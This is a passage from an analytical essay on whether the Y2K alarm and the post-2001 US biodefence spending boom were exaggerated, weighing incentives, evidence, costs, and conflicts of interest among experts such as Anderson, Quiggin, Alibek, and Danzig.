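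Inside companies, computing departments could get money for equipment they had wanted anyway. Anderson saw the same thing at Cambridge, where some departments listed a model of PC as needing replacement when others reported that it only needed its date reset, and one asked for a new microwave oven for its staff room.

Others had reasons to play down the danger. Companies paying for repairs would have been glad to hear that the work was unnecessary. Insurers feared claims, and by mid-1999 they were dismissing most cost estimates as speculation, according to the Society of Actuaries' *The Untold Story of Risk and Insurance*. IBM and Microsoft had reputations to protect and could be sued over products they had sold. By September 1998, customers had sued Intuit over its accounting program Quicken and Symantec over Norton AntiVirus, which had sold so well during the Michelangelo scare. Shareholders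 had also sued companies for exaggerating how much Y2K business they could win.

A writer for The New York Review of Books spent six months asking software executives and professional programmers about Y2K and found none with serious concerns. Charles Simonyi of Microsoft rated his concern at zero out of ten. They knew the subject well, but an executive whose company might have to pay for failures has good reason to say there won't be many.

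Some people exaggerated because they thought it would help. Rob England, whose job at a software vendor was to promote Y2K work, told Columbia Engineering that certain people had overhyped the problem but that "organizations needed panicking", since most did little until the last two years. Thomas lists both the need to attract attention and sales as causes of exaggeration. To an outsider, exaggeration meant to help looks the same as exaggeration meant to sell, and Rob England had a commercial motive too.

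Quiggin thinks commercial interests explain less than people suppose. In his view, the repair industry amplified an existing concern and did not lobby much for government programmes. He looks instead at the customers, who had their own reasons to agree.

### Why it was safer to overspend

A manager might have to choose between repairing a system for $1 million and waiting to fix it if it breaks. If waiting carries a 1% chance of a $20 million failure, the expected loss is $200,000, so the company does better to wait. But the manager has reasons to choose the repair. If she waits and nothing happens, she gets modest credit for saving money, but if the system fails, she will have ignored a widely reported danger. If she pays for the repair and nothing happens, she can say that the repair worked.

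Quiggin argues that this imbalance explains the spending more than lobbying does. The threat of lawsuits made the imbalance worse, especially in the United States, where juries had shown little sympathy for organisations that knew of a small risk and ignored it. Y2K was easy to explain to a jury, and a company could remove the fault completely if it spent enough, so any failure would look like a decision to spend too little.

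In 1997 a Michigan supermarket, Produce Palace, filed the first American lawsuit over the Y2K fault. It sued the maker of its cash registers because they crashed, sometimes for hours, when a customer used a card that expired after 1999. The maker said that it had no contract with the shop and that another company had installed the registers, but it still paid $240,000 of a $250,000 settlement. Meanwhile, insurers drafted clauses that excluded date failures from their policies, which would leave companies to bear such losses themselves.

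Auditors also put pressure on companies. They normally approve a company's accounts on the assumption that it will keep trading, and they wrote to clients that they would need proof that critical systems would work in 2000. Directors found this harder to ignore than a consultant's brochure because it threatened their accounts. Accountancy firms such as Deloitte also sold Y2K consulting, so the profession could earn money by helping to produce the proof its auditors asked for.

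Companies then wrote to their suppliers for assurances, and the suppliers' lawyers wrote replies that promised almost nothing. A customer who wanted certainty had to test or replace the equipment. A large company could also decide to pay for repairs it doubted it needed, because a failure would be so damaging. BT, the British telephone company, reportedly spent about £300 million. One of its software managers later said that around 70% of the concerns proved unfounded, but that BT could not have taken the chance of ignoring them. Spending by companies like BT is therefore evidence that they took the risk seriously, but not that they thought disaster was likely.

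The Y2K Act, which Congress passed in July 1999, reduced companies' liability for doing too little about Y2K. It gave companies ninety days to fix a fault before a customer could sue, limited class actions, and made each company responsible only for its share of the harm. It capped punitive damages against firms with fewer than fifty employees at $250,000. But it set no limit on ordinary compensation, so a manager who had done nothing could still cost the company a great deal. The act also came late, after Americans had spent about $30 billion a year on the problem for more than two years.

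Technology companies and the US Chamber of Commerce lobbied hard for the act, while trial lawyers and consumer groups opposed it. President Clinton had promised a veto but signed it. Mulvin describes the act as a major gain for people who had long wanted to limit lawsuits against business. Technology companies thus had reason to calm their customers about Y2K while persuading Congress that the bug might lead to a ruinous number of lawsuits.

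### Anderson's study at Cambridge

Ross Anderson had more to gain from the alarm than from questioning it. He taught computer security at Cambridge and had worked as a consultant on disaster recovery. When he warned about Y2K in 1997 and 1998, the press covered him heavily and the British Foreign Office asked for his help. In 1996 he had bought a secluded country house with a wood-fired stove and a well, partly in case the bug caused civil unrest.

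He also had a reason for doubt. Computer manufacturers had sponsored papers claiming that an average firm could not survive long without its computers, a claim that helped them sell backup machines. After an IRA bomb in the City of London destroyed the systems of hundreds of firms, he found no report of any going out of business.

Cambridge gave him a way to test the Y2K claims. The university had more than 150 departments, institutes and colleges, which treated patients, ran particle accelerators, housed students and operated aircraft. In July 1998 he told their representatives that there was perhaps a 5% chance of serious national disruption and a 20% chance of no measurable economic damage. Over the next few months each body listed its systems and marked the critical ones. Staff tested these, or asked the supplier where a test was impossible or risky.

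Most systems had no fault. Of those that did, the largest group, mainly PCs, needed only a manual date change in January. In others, the error didn't matter to the users, or affected only researchers who had built their own instruments. Suppliers had already sent corrections for the expensive machines, such as medical scanners. The remaining systems, including radiation counters, burglar alarms and electronic door locks, could not be corrected, and the university replaced them.

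Anderson concluded that none of the faults would have seriously disrupted the university even if everyone had ignored them until January 2000. A broken electronic lock, for instance, could be replaced with a metal one in half an hour. The web version of *The Millennium Bug* puts the total cost at under £200,000, less than 0.1% of the university's annual turnover.

The study had weaknesses. Staff often had to rely on what suppliers told them, and two entries for the same model of instrument disagreed. But since departments had an incentive to report too many faults, these errors probably made the problem look worse than it was. More importantly, a university can send its students home if its computers fail, so the result may not hold for a bank, which cannot run for long without them. Anderson applied his result mainly to small and medium-sized businesses, and still thought that a big company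 or two might collapse.

His change of view showed in his private life too. By December 1999 the well at his country house had broken, and he wasn't sure that he could be bothered to fix it. But he published the study only that month, when companies had already spent most of the money. He later told Ambasna-Jones that he had realised by the start of 1999 that people were greatly exaggerating the risks, but had decided it would be better to reassure them later in the year. Few people wanted the reassurance when it came. Officials seemed worried about being criticised for taking unnecessary precautions, and a press release to more than 400 organisations led to four radio interviews.

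## Did the Y2K repairs prevent a disaster?

Shortly after 1 January 2000, John Koskinen, who had chaired President Clinton's Y2K council, said that if everyone had stopped work two years earlier, "the world as we knew it would end". Quiggin, who quotes him, thinks that most of the money spent specifically on Y2K did no good. They disagree about how much harm the repairs prevented. Working that out means comparing the recorded harm with the harm the world would have suffered without the repairs, which can only be estimated from indirect evidence, mainly what engineers found in tests and what happened to people who did very little to prepare.

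### What failed

The most serious failure that Thomas describes was in PathLAN, a program that nine British hospitals used to help screen pregnant women for the risk of Down's syndrome. It had worked for ten years, but from January 2000 it got the women's dates of birth wrong. More than 150 women received incorrect results, and some at high risk were told that they needed no further tests. Nobody noticed until a health visitor in Yorkshire saw an unusually high number of babies with the condition.

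A botched Y2K repair left the US Defense Department unable to process any satellite intelligence for two and a half hours, starting at midnight GMT on New Year's Eve. For several days afterwards, only a small amount of data came through from five satellites.

In the last days of 1999, card terminals that the bank HSBC supplied to British retailers began rejecting valid cards because the terminals checked dates four working days ahead. Retailers claimed to have lost $5 million in sales. After New Year, some shops charged customers repeatedly for the same purchase. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, reports that these shops had not installed a free upgrade to their payment software, CyberCash.

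Most other failures were trivial. A video shop in New York State billed a customer $91,250 for renting a film for a hundred years, and 800 slot machines shut down in Delaware.

The record is less clear for nuclear power. Thomas lists 15 reactor shutdowns in four countries, but his source is a news page that is no longer online. The Senate Special Committee lists minor faults at seven plants, none in a safety system, and a 45% drop in output at one Ukrainian plant. It mentions no shutdowns, though it could not verify the individual reports.

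Many small faults probably never became public. Thirty-two countries, including Britain and Germany, reported no incidents to the official international website, although news services had found some in those countries. Senator Robert Bennett, the committee's chairman, said people abroad were embarrassed, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*. But a country couldn't have hidden a national blackout or a collapsed bank, so there was clearly no disaster.

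### The people who did little

Quiggin bases his case on those who made few preparations. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the bug was. The British campaign Taskforce 2000 told travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around New Year. The American and Australian governments planned to withdraw all but essential embassy staff from some unprepared countries, and partly did so. Those countries fared about as well as those that had spent heavily.

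Small firms and schools in the English-speaking countries also had few reported failures. President Clinton's council had worried about America's 23 million small businesses, many of which were not ready, but it received few reports of failures. The council's explanation was that firms tend not to report faults they fix quickly. Surveys before New Year had found that over 70% of companies had already experienced Y2K faults, and the public had heard about almost none of them. Quiggin concludes that most small businesses had successfully used "fix on failure", leaving non-critical systems alone until they broke. He thinks large companies and governments should have done the same with most of their systems and concentrated on the few that had to run continuously, such as an aircraft's navigation system.

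He also argues that people could have known this in advance. Gartner expected 35% of failures to happen during 1999, which implies about twice as many in 2000. Nobody reported a critical failure in 1999, so Quiggin's best estimate for 2000 was zero, even without further repairs. That conclusion is too strong. If critical failures happen at random, a year with none is compatible with an expected number as high as three, at the usual 95% level of confidence, which would allow for five or six in 2000. Also, 1999 mainly tested accounting systems, because many organisations began their 2000 financial year then. A Gartner chart reprinted by the Senate Special Committee shows failures of embedded chips peaking at New Year. The lack of critical failures in 1999 was therefore good evidence about accounting systems such as payrolls, but much less informative about systems that relied on embedded chips,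 such as power stations.

Two of his other claims need correcting. The first is that European countries had done "little or nothing", but he also reports that Italy worked on its critical systems. Italy's experience is therefore evidence about repairing only critical systems, the policy he recommends, and not about doing nothing. The second is that only English-speaking countries responded systematically on a large scale. But the Senate committee cites analysts who thought that Denmark and the Netherlands had spent about as much per person as the United States. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), a body that the World Bank funded under United Nations auspices, ranked Sweden first of 50 countries in spending, after adjusting for how many automated systems each had.

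Thomas reproduces the centre's figures for Italy and the United States, which use telephone lines as a rough substitute for the number of computers. In 1999 Italy spent $2.5 billion, or about $97 per line, and the United States spent $34 billion, or about $195 per line. Italy's spending was therefore substantial, at about half the American rate. But these figures cover only 1999, when Italy had just started and Americans had already done most of their work. The market research firm IDC, which supplied the spending data, put the American total for all years at $134 billion. If Italy did all its work in 1999, the United States spent about eight times as much per line over the whole period.

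The comparison is stronger at the extremes. On the centre's index, Sweden spent $318 and Bulgaria $2. The only Bulgarian fault on the Senate committee's list is that some internet servers were unavailable shortly after midnight. Bulgaria probably depended less on computers in ways the index doesn't measure. Even so, it is hard to believe that Bulgaria could have spent less than a hundredth as much as Sweden and escaped serious trouble if the danger had been as great as people feared.

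### What the repairers found

Thomas, who led Deloitte's Y2K services internationally, points to faults that engineers found before they could do damage. In 1997 Chrysler set the clocks at a Michigan assembly plant forward to 31 December 1999. The security system shut down and would not let anyone in or out, and the clocks that recorded workers' hours stopped working. In 1998 a Swedish utility set the date in a reactor's computers forward to 1 January 2000, and the computers shut the reactor down. Britain's Ministry of Defence discovered that its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles would not have fired. About 10% of the machines that read Visa cards could not handle cards expiring after 1999, so Visa asked banks to stop issuing those cards for a time and later threatened banks with fines.

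These examples make it very unlikely that the fault was a myth. They are weaker evidence about how much harm the repairs prevented. A reactor that shuts itself down has gone into its safest state, and the harm is lost electricity. The disruption at Chrysler would have been brief, because people can open a gate by hand. Thomas also reports that one error found on BP's oil platforms justified the cost of the company's entire programme, but he heard this from his own consultants, who had found the error.

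Official reviewers in 2000 also concluded that the money had been well spent. The Senate Special Committee called the effort justified because testimony and research in 1998 and early 1999 had convinced it that the risks were too grave for anything less. This supports the decision given what people knew at the time, but doesn't show that the repairs prevented a disaster. The committee also reported that by the last quarter of 1999 tests pointed to a failure rate for embedded chips of 0.001%, compared with earlier projections of 2% to 3%. Those projections, the most frightening part of the alarm, had been at least 2,000 times too high. The low failure rate supports Quiggin on the size of the danger, but the timing of the tests weakens his claim that the evidence was decisive by the middle of 1999.

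A U.S. House subcommittee concluded that federal agencies had not wasted the $8 billion they spent on Y2K. Computerworld's *U.S. Congress Backs Federal Efforts on Y2K* (2000) reports that the subcommittee's chairman, Stephen Horn, argued that private companies had also spent heavily, and that their boards would never have let them waste money. But boards also had reason to fear lawsuits and auditors, so their spending is weak evidence.

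The UK Government's review, *Modernising Government in Action* (2000), reports that officials checked more than 300,000 critical systems. The Ministry of Defence alone found over 30,000 vulnerable systems, about 1,700 of them critical, and spent around £150 million. The review reports that 35% needed fixing and 18% needed major work, but doesn't specify whether these are shares of all the vulnerable systems or only of the critical ones. Either way, many systems needed repair. The review credits the repairs with the smooth New Year, but the New Year would have been just as smooth if most of the faults had been harmless.

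### Could the unprepared have relied on other people's repairs?

Defenders of the repairs answer the Italian example by arguing that suppliers sent their corrections all over the world, so people who didn't prepare "were protected thanks to the efforts of those who did", as The Conversation puts it. Economists call this a spillover. The explanation is plausible, but it fits only some systems.

A single repair can reach many users most easily when they share a standard product. If the maker of an accounting program corrects it once, the correction is available to every customer and comes with every new copy. But existing customers had to install it. The shops that double-charged their customers hadn't installed a free upgrade that was available. In Kazakhstan, air conditioning and lifts failed in government buildings because nobody had installed upgrades from the manufacturer, Johnson Controls.

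Everyone also gained from repairs to shared services. A bakery that ignored the bug still had electricity, telephones and a working bank, because larger organisations had repaired the systems behind them. According to the Senate Special Committee, multinational companies also repaired their sites abroad and pushed the host countries to prepare.

Late starters could also use what earlier engineers had learned. The first engineers to examine a power station didn't know which of its chips might fail, so they had to test them all. They found serious risks in only a few kinds of equipment, and later engineers could go straight to those. The International Y2K Cooperation Center says this is why late starters paid so much less. It also says that a "failure" in an embedded chip often meant only that managers received wrong information, while the service carried on.

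None of this could help an organisation that ran its own old programs and didn't repair them, because other organisations' corrections wouldn't fit those programs and it didn't use the cheap repair tools. If Y2K faults were generally disastrous, such organisations should have suffered badly. The Senate committee's unverified list gives some idea of what happened to them. Twenty small Italian town governments had miscellaneous problems, and a court system in Bari erased its data for 1999. More than 15% of small businesses in France had faults in their finance, staff or production systems, while surveys found computer failures at about 5% of private firms in Britain. The two figures cover different kinds of firm, but they suggest that preparation may have reduced the number of failures and that most failures cost little.

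Another cheap option for many countries was to set their computers' clocks back to an earlier year. The committee says most repairs outside the United States were of this kind and would have to be redone properly later. Other countries switched to manual operation or kept extra staff on duty overnight.

Against the spillover argument, Quiggin says that if the danger lay in huge numbers of individual devices that each needed checking, other people's checks could not have removed it. He adds that if copying others worked for Italy, Australia should have tried it too. That is a good point about Australia, but not every country could have copied others, since somebody had to do the first tests.

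However, the people who did nothing were relying on a world where others had made repairs, so their experience can't show what would have happened if everybody had done nothing. In January 2000 a small firm with a broken payroll program could find a programmer to fix it, because the banks and telephone companies didn't need all the programmers that week. Quiggin answers that failures would not all have come at once, because accounting programs use dates that reach different distances into the past and future. That is probably true of accounting programs, but nobody has ever tested it on a large scale.

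### Which repairs were worth the money?

A simple calculation helps to separate the useful repairs from the wasteful ones. Let *p* be the chance that a system will fail if nobody repairs it, *L* the loss if it does, *a* the share of that loss that a repair averts, and *C* the cost of the repair. Then

value of repair = *p* × *a* × *L* − *C*.

Imagine a company with 1,000 systems, of which 20 are critical. All the numbers below are invented.

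| | Critical system | Ordinary system |
|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | 20 | 980 |
| Chance of failure (*p*) | 10% | 10% |
| Loss if it fails (*L*) | $1,000,000 | $50,000 |
| Share of loss averted (*a*) | 90% | 90% |
| Cost of repair (*C*) | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Value of repairing one | +$80,000 | −$5,500 |
| Value of repairing them all | +$1.6 million | −$5.39 million |

Compared with doing nothing, the company gains $1.6 million if it repairs only its critical systems and loses about $3.8 million if it repairs everything. Critical and non-critical systems are equally likely to fail, so a long list of faults from the testers would not be enough to decide which ones to repair.

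Now suppose that a critical failure would cost $5 million. Repairing everything would then save $3.4 million compared with doing nothing, even though 98% of the budget would still go to repairs that cost more than they saved. So Thomas could be right that the whole effort was worthwhile even if Quiggin is right that most of the spending was waste.

Repairing ordinary systems would become worthwhile if so many failed at once that companies had to wait weeks for a programmer, because the loss from each failure would grow. In this example, the repairs are worth their cost once that loss exceeds about $111,000.

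Fix on failure also depends on somebody noticing the failure. The hospitals' screening program kept producing results that looked normal, and by the time anyone saw the pattern it was too late to repeat the tests. For a system like that, the loss can be very large even if the program can be corrected in an afternoon.

The same calculation can be done for one real case. Britain's tax authority, the Inland Revenue, spent £30 million on the bug. The UK Government estimated that dealing with a failure of its main collection systems could have cost up to ten times as much. At that upper limit, repairs that were certain to work were worth the money if the chance of failure without them was above 10%. A chance that high seems plausible for old programs full of dates, but much less so for microwave ovens, which Quiggin recalls in *Y2K* that officials wanted an organisation to check when he sat on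 its board. In the same discussion, 25 years after the event, he agrees that it was important to repair critical systems such as satellite navigation.

In January 2000, IDC estimated that organisations worldwide had overspent by about $70 billion. Computerworld's *Did IS Spend Too Much on Y2K Bug Fix?* breaks this down into $40 billion to $50 billion on repairs, $19.9 billion on contingency plans and $6.5 billion on extra staff for New Year. IDC put total spending at $320 billion, so by its estimate a little over a fifth was unnecessary, much less than Quiggin's "most".

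The estimate depends on how much spending would have been enough, and Computerworld does not explain how IDC decided that. IDC also had a stake, because it sold research about the computer industry and a striking number in the first weeks of January was good publicity. John Gantz, who led the work, called the excess a "hype tax" and blamed politicians, the media and consultants. He did not mention analysts, although firms like his had supplied the press with forecasts for years.

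### How people judged the motives

After New Year passed quietly, many people decided that consultants and manufacturers had invented the problem to make money. The belief lasted, and in 2021 a National Preparedness Commission report was still disputing the popular view that experts had exaggerated (Resilience First, 2021). But a quiet New Year is very weak evidence about motives, because it could have followed either honest or dishonest warnings.

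Quiggin does not think the Y2K effort was a scam, and blames conformity more than greed. One manager told Computerworld that he had warned his senior colleagues about overspending eighteen months earlier, when a leading consultancy was advising them. They reprimanded him, and he "meekly went back" to writing contingency plans. His story fits both greed and conformity, since the consultancy was selling advice and his colleagues punished him for doubting the spending.

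Nearly everyone who judged the outcome had an interest in it. The Senate committee had held 35 hearings to push organisations into action, and its final report devoted a section to its own contributions. The British government reviewed its own programme, and a minister told Parliament in January 2000 that the aim was to capture "lessons and benefits" (Hansard, 2000). The programme had cost central government £380 million (Hansard, *Millennium Bug*). Quiggin's reputation was also at stake, because he had published sceptical articles in 1999 and the quiet New Year made him look right.

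A thorough official evaluation might have settled some of this, but Quiggin complains that there wasn't one. Australia reported on an estimated A$12 billion of public and private spending in a 17-page report and a press release, neither of which weighed costs against benefits. Quiggin suspects that the A$12 billion estimate was too high. President Clinton's council produced about 30 pages, mostly on its own activities. Twenty-five years later, Quiggin still knew of no serious evaluation.

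In 2000, while the records were fresh, investigators could have compared similar organisations that had and hadn't made repairs. They could also have checked a sample of the equipment that suppliers had told customers to replace. Nobody seems to have done either. Thomas says some suppliers told customers to replace equipment they knew was sound, but it is impossible to say how many did.

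## Bioterrorism warnings and the biodefence boom after 2001

Warnings about bioterrorism can't be checked on a set date, as the Y2K warnings could be on 1 January 2000, because an attack that doesn't happen this year may still happen next year. The United States spent tens of billions of dollars in response to these warnings, and some of the money went to people who had given them, or to their employers.

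### The warnings

Officials had good reasons to worry about biological weapons before 2001. Leitenberg (2005) reviews the history in *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat*, a monograph for the US Army War College. Between 1989 and 1992 Western governments discovered that the Soviet Union had secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, in breach of a treaty. In 1995 United Nations inspectors confirmed that Iraq had produced and stockpiled such weapons. That year Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway, and investigators learned that it had also spent four years trying to produce and spread two biological agents.

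Aum's record supported both sides of the later argument. The cult was wealthy and wanted to kill large numbers of people with disease, but it never obtained virulent strains and apparently couldn't work properly with the strains it had.

The alarm about bioterrorism came before most of the biodefence funding. President Clinton announced a $420 million plan to stockpile antibiotics and vaccines in 1998, according to Columbia University's *The demon in the freezer?*. Wright (2006) argues in *Terrorists and biological weapons* that by the end of Clinton's presidency, most people in government assumed that terrorists with biological weapons were a huge threat, despite informed dissent.

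The best-known warning was Dark Winter, an exercise run in June 2001 by a biodefence centre at Johns Hopkins University and three partner organisations. Former officials played the president and his advisers during an imaginary smallpox attack on three American states. Within two weeks of game time, the disease had reached 25 states and vaccine was running out. The organisers projected that it could eventually kill a million people. They had assumed that each patient would infect ten others, which critics thought too many. Halving that number would reduce the new cases in the third round of infection from 1,000 to 125 for each initial case.

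In the autumn of 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax to news organisations and two senators. The letters infected 22 people and killed five. Many had thought such an attack was only hypothetical, and politicians' warnings now grew more confident. In January 2005 William Frist, the Republican leader in the Senate, called biological attack the greatest existential threat in the world and predicted an "inevitable bio-terror attack" within ten years. Leitenberg quotes a similar statement from Tara O'Toole, who had helped to design Dark Winter and by then headed another biodefence centre, at the University of Pittsburgh.

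### How the budget grew

The clearest annual figures are in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Federal Funding for Biological Weapons Prevention and Defense* (2007). They include military spending and the cost of protecting the mail, so the last column of the table subtracts both to give a rough figure for civilian biodefence.

| Fiscal year | All spending ($ million) | Without the Defense Department and Postal Service ($ million) |
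|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 1,327 | 418 |
| 2002 | 4,970 | 3,337 |
| 2003 | 5,604 | 4,551 |
| 2004 | 7,206 | 5,960 |
| 2005 | 9,509 | 7,671 |
| 2006 | 6,722 | 5,043 |
| 2007 | 6,222 | 4,816 |
| 2008 (requested) | 6,770 | 5,080 |

Fiscal 2001 ended on 30 September, days before doctors identified the first anthrax case. US civilian biodefence spending rose eightfold in the following year and by 2005 was eighteen times its 2001 level. The 2005 figure is inflated by about $2.5 billion for Project BioShield, a fund for buying drugs and vaccines over several years. Without that, spending was about twelve times the 2001 level.

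The increase lasted. Sell and Watson (2013), in *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014*, used a slightly wider definition of civilian spending and found that it stayed between about $5.5 billion and $5.9 billion in every year from 2006 to 2013 except 2009, when BioShield received another large sum. They also found that only $13.9 billion of the $78.8 billion budgeted for 2001 to 2014 was for programmes that dealt solely with biological attacks. The rest was for work such as hospital preparedness and basic research on infection, which would also be useful in a natural epidemic. The country probably got a lot of ordinary public health for its money, and people who wanted money for ordinary public health had probably also learned to call it biodefence.

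In *Avoiding the Plague*, a study for a defence think tank, Sherman (2007) found that only about $146 million of some $8 billion in biodefence spending in 2007 went on stopping terrorists from getting dangerous microbes. Sherman wanted more spent on this, including on better laboratory security and stronger export controls. He considered it prudent to plan for a mass-casualty attack, although he thought some people had overstated how easy one would be. He found significant waste but still recommended spending another $1 billion to $5 billion a year, mainly on new drugs.

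### Did officials exaggerate on purpose?

Leitenberg went much further than Sherman. He charged that officials and the experts around them had exaggerated the threat of bioterrorism systematically and deliberately.

Leitenberg makes a good case that the warnings were exaggerated. Official estimates of the number of countries with offensive biological weapons programmes peaked at about 13 in mid-2001, then fell by a quarter to a third. Al-Qaida had worked on biological weapons for several years, but when American forces occupied Afghanistan it had apparently obtained no pathogens and had not begun laboratory work. Government exercises nevertheless repeatedly featured terrorists releasing plague or smallpox in a form that Leitenberg considered far beyond the abilities of any known terrorist group.

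He also compares bioterrorism with malaria, tuberculosis and AIDS, which were killing about five million people a year. This comparison is weaker, because a count of past deaths can't measure the risk of a disaster that might happen once in a century. His comparison with pandemic influenza is better, because influenza pandemics are also rare and killed a million people or more three times in the twentieth century. In the 2006 budget, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, was to receive $1.76 billion for biodefence and planned to spend $120 million on influenza.

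It is much harder to show that the exaggeration was deliberate. In a foreword to the monograph, the director of the institute that published it complains that Congress appropriated almost $30 billion in four years "in the absence of virtually any threat analysis". If so, officials were negligent, but they can't have been hiding the results of an analysis, since they had none. The inflated estimates of foreign programmes could likewise have come from cautious analysts who assumed the worst about what they couldn't see.

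The people who designed the exercises also had an innocent reason to imagine a huge attack, since a small one would not have shown where hospitals and governments would break down. Sherman used the exercises to argue that the federal government should take charge in such an emergency and that senior officials should practise regularly. The scenario becomes a problem when an audience mistakes it for a forecast. Some organisers may have welcomed that mistake, like the software salesman who thought that organisations "needed panicking" over Y2K, but proving it would require private letters or minutes.

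Anthony Fauci's conduct is hard to reconcile with a deliberate campaign. He directed the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), which received most of NIH's biodefence money, and he had spoken constantly about bioterrorism. In February 2005 he said publicly that an influenza pandemic was the greater threat. He risked little by saying so, since his institute also funded influenza research, but someone protecting a false alarm would have had little reason to say it.

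Exaggerated warnings may also have done harm. In a 1999 memo, the al-Qaida leader Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote that the group had become aware of biological and chemical weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy such weapons were to make. The journalist Alan Cullison found the memo on a computer in Kabul.

### The microbiologists' complaint

In March 2005, 758 microbiologists complained to the director of NIH that biodefence was taking money from more useful research. The journal Science published their letter as *An Open Letter to Elias Zerhouni* (Altman, Bassler and colleagues, 2005). Richard Ebright of Rutgers University, who organised it, had compared grants before and after the change in policy. Grants for work on the microbes that most worried biodefence planners had risen from 33 in the fiscal years 1996 to 2000 to 497 since then. Grants for other disease-causing microbes had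 fallen by 27%, from 627 to 457, and grants for the harmless microbes that biologists use as models had fallen by 41%, from 490 to 289. The letter called this "a crisis for NIH-supported microbiological research".

The people who signed the letter also stood to gain from the alarm they raised. The Daily Princetonian's *Biologists criticize NIH focus* (2005) reports that all of them had either served on or received grants through two NIH groups that judged proposals in bacteriology and related fields. They were defending their own field's funding, as critics accuse climate scientists of doing.

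NIH denied that it had diverted any money. NIAID's *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005) makes two main arguments, the first being that the biodefence money was new. The government had already decided to spend about $1.5 billion a year on biodefence research, and if NIH had not taken the money, the Defense Department or the Department of Homeland Security would have. NIAID's budget for everything else rose by about half between 2000 and 2005, from $1.74 billion to $2.65 billion.

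The second argument is that Ebright's count was flawed. His figures came from only four grant-review panels, when between 21 and 30 panels handled work on bacterial physiology. He also compared a five-year period with one eight months shorter.

The last objection, that the periods differ in length, is easy to test. If grants arrived evenly through the year, grants for other disease-causing microbes fell from about 125 a year to 105, or 16%, and grants for model microbes fell from 98 a year to 67, or 32%. The unequal periods therefore explain some of the decline, but well under half of it for model microbes. The objection about panels is more serious, because Ebright's four panels may have been losing applications to other panels.

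NIAID's figures lend the microbiologists some support. The number of its non-biodefence research grants was on course to fall nearly 6%, from 3,478 in 2003 to 3,280 in 2005, while biodefence grants rose from 491 to 887. NIAID blamed the rising cost of each grant after its budget had levelled off. That is plausible, but NIAID was not neutral, since its biodefence budget had grown from $33 million in 2000 to $1.66 billion in 2005.

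Both sides' figures could be right. Support for infectious disease research as a whole grew, while support for a few areas of basic bacteriology probably fell. An assessment cited by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point found the numbers too "convoluted" to settle the matter. In *NIH scientists criticize agency*, Miller reports that 77 NIH staff scientists then joined the protest. They had less to gain than the original signatories because they did not depend on the outside grants in dispute, and they were criticising their employer.

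When the microbiologists questioned the alarm, a Washington Post editorial accused them of failing to grasp what security officials had said about al-Qaida's intentions, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Balancing Public Health and Bioterrorism Defenses* (2005). But those statements were part of what needed checking.

### Ken Alibek and Richard Danzig

Ken Alibek, a leading expert on biological weapons, had been a senior official in the Soviet programme before he moved to the United States in 1992. He published a book about the programme in 1999. In *Selling the threat of bioterrorism* (2007), he told the Los Angeles Times that an attack could kill "hundreds of millions, if not billions" of people. By then he and organisations that employed him had received about $28 million in federal grants and contracts. He was also raising money for a factory in Ukraine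 and hoped to sell its drugs to the American emergency stockpile. In response, he said that his focus had been scientific and that he wanted to raise awareness.

His account of the Soviet programme and his forecasts should be judged separately. Other defectors and Russian officials confirmed that the programme existed, so he was a good witness to what a superpower had done with thousands of staff and almost unlimited money. His experience gave him no special knowledge of what a terrorist group could do, and Aum's failure suggests that such a group could do far less. He may well have believed his forecasts. A man who has spent seventeen years making such weapons will find them easy to imagine, and self-serving bias would also incline him to believe the forecasts.

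Richard Danzig's case is better documented. He had been Secretary of the Navy under President Clinton and advised the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security on bioterrorism. Willman (2013) reported in *Anthrax drug brings $334 million to Pentagon advisor's biotech firm* that Danzig had also joined the board of Human Genome Sciences, a biotechnology company, in May 2001. Later that year, with his encouragement, the company began testing a drug that might treat anthrax when antibiotics failed.

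From 2002 Danzig led private seminars on bioterrorism for senior officials. In August 2003 he circulated a Pentagon-funded report in which he warned that terrorists could quite easily produce antibiotic-resistant anthrax and that the government should have a drug against it "as soon as possible". Three months earlier, the chief executive of a company developing such a drug had told Congress that the company needed a government commitment to buy it before development could continue. The government eventually paid $334 million for 65,000 doses, about $5,100 each, and was still the only customer in 2013. Danzig received at least $1,054,255 from the company over eleven years.

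Experts disputed the central claim. The geneticist Paul Keim told Willman that making resistant anthrax was beyond even someone with graduate training, and that the resulting strain would usually be far less dangerous. Danzig had conceded the second point in a footnote. American intelligence agencies had never established that any country or terrorist group had a resistant anthrax weapon.

Danzig said that he had spoken about policy in general and never lobbied for the drug, and Willman reports no evidence that he lobbied. Danzig had also disclosed his directorship in a footnote to the 2003 report, which invited readers to judge whether it distorted his views, and he said that he had declared it on his confidential government forms. But Willman found seven papers by Danzig on bioterrorism, and only the 2003 report mentioned the company. Philip Russell, a retired general who had helped to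 lead the government's preparations, had attended the seminars without knowing about the directorship and called it "a horrible conflict of interest". John Vitko, a senior Homeland Security official who often asked Danzig for advice, hadn't known either, and neither had five others. One former official said that Danzig told him about it at their first meeting. After the article appeared, Senator Claire McCaskill asked for a review of the purchase, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senator seeks review of government purchase of anthrax drug* (2013).

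He was concerned about biological weapons before he had a stake in the company, and had published an article on them in an American medical journal in 1997, four years before he joined its board. He made the specific claim about resistant anthrax after joining, but said he got it from people with more technical skill. One of them, a White House adviser, confirmed having had the same worry. He also argued that, resistance aside, the drug might help patients diagnosed too late for antibiotics alone. He was therefore probably sincere about the danger, but the word "easy" went beyond the evidence in a way that suited the company.

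Danzig said he would have told officials about his directorship if he had thought it "might cause somebody who knew about it to discount my views". But he was poorly placed to judge that impartially. His listeners needed to know about the directorship so they could ask a second expert how easy the weapon really was.

### The allegation against Bruce Ivins

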